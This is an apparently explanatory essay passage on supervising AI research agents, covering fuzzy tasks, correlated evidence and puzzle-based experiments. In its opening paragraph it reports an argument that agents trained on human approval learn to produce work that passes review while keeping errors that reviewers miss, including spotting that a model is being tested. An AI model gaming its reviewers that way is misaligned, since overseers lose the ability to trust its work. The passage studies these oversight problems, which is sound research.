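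The argument starts from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment implies about a model's behaviour after release. If people train agents on human judgements of such work, the agents will learn to produce work that people approve of, and the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some may be mistakes no human researcher would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

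Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one assumption, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and the studies are worthless. The chance that the model is dangerous is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

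That is about fifty times as high, even though no individual study contains an error. This would also be a problem for debate. A critic can point to the one faulty step in a 40-step calculation, but here the mistake lies in how the studies are combined.

Scientists in other fields correct such mistakes over time, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible medium. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers may not get the chance, because the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous model.

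Agents could instead train on tasks that people can judge, in the hope that the skill carries over to tasks that people can't. Puzzles would be an extreme version of this approach. However, confirming that the skill has carried over requires scoring the harder tasks, which people can't do. The same objection applies to findings about supervision. A supervision method that works on every puzzle, and on every task that experts can score, could still fail on the tasks where it is most needed.

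Bowkis and colleagues argue that serious errors could survive review, but they do not estimate how often. They acknowledge that many of current models' mistakes are fairly easy to catch. The flaws in the two AI research papers from 2026 fit that description, although the people who caught them had spent months on the same questions.

### What controlled tasks can still do

A defender of puzzles can accept all of this and reply that simple tasks let researchers isolate causes. Hard2Verify changed the difficulty of the problems, the strength of the students and the kind of answer all at once, so no one can tell which change hurt the judges' performance most. With a puzzle generator, a researcher can change them one at a time.

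Generators can also produce some features that ordinary puzzles lack. Suppose ten witnesses report that a bridge is safe, and each independent report doubles the odds that it is. If the odds start even, ten independent reports raise them to 1,024 to 1. But if six of the witnesses are repeating what one person told them, there are only five independent reports, and the odds are 32 to 1. A program can generate many such problems, vary how much the witnesses share, and score a supervisor's estimate against the exact answer. This would test one part of the evidence problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, but not the harder part, in which nobody knows which sources are connected.

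Puzzles are also an easy way to show that a general claim is false. If someone claims that a training method works whenever the supervisor is right more than 60% of the time, one well-run puzzle experiment can refute it by showing that the method fails with a supervisor that is right 70% of the time. A success would show much less, because the method might depend on something peculiar to puzzles. A failure on one task counts against a method only if the method was supposed to work on that kind of task. For example, training through intermediate models helped in chess but did little on language tasks, so a team that had tried it only on language tasks might have abandoned a method that works elsewhere.

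Bowkis and colleagues say that most of the research they propose needs tasks with known answers. They suggest problems that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and research questions that were settled after a model's training data ends. Both are much closer to open-ended work than a logic puzzle is. Researchers could use puzzles to measure how supervision changes with the gap between supervisor and model, write down a prediction for surgery or contract law, and then test it on answers that experts have already marked. *FindTheFlaws* supplies such answers, but Recchia and colleagues used them to test models individually, not to have one model supervise another.
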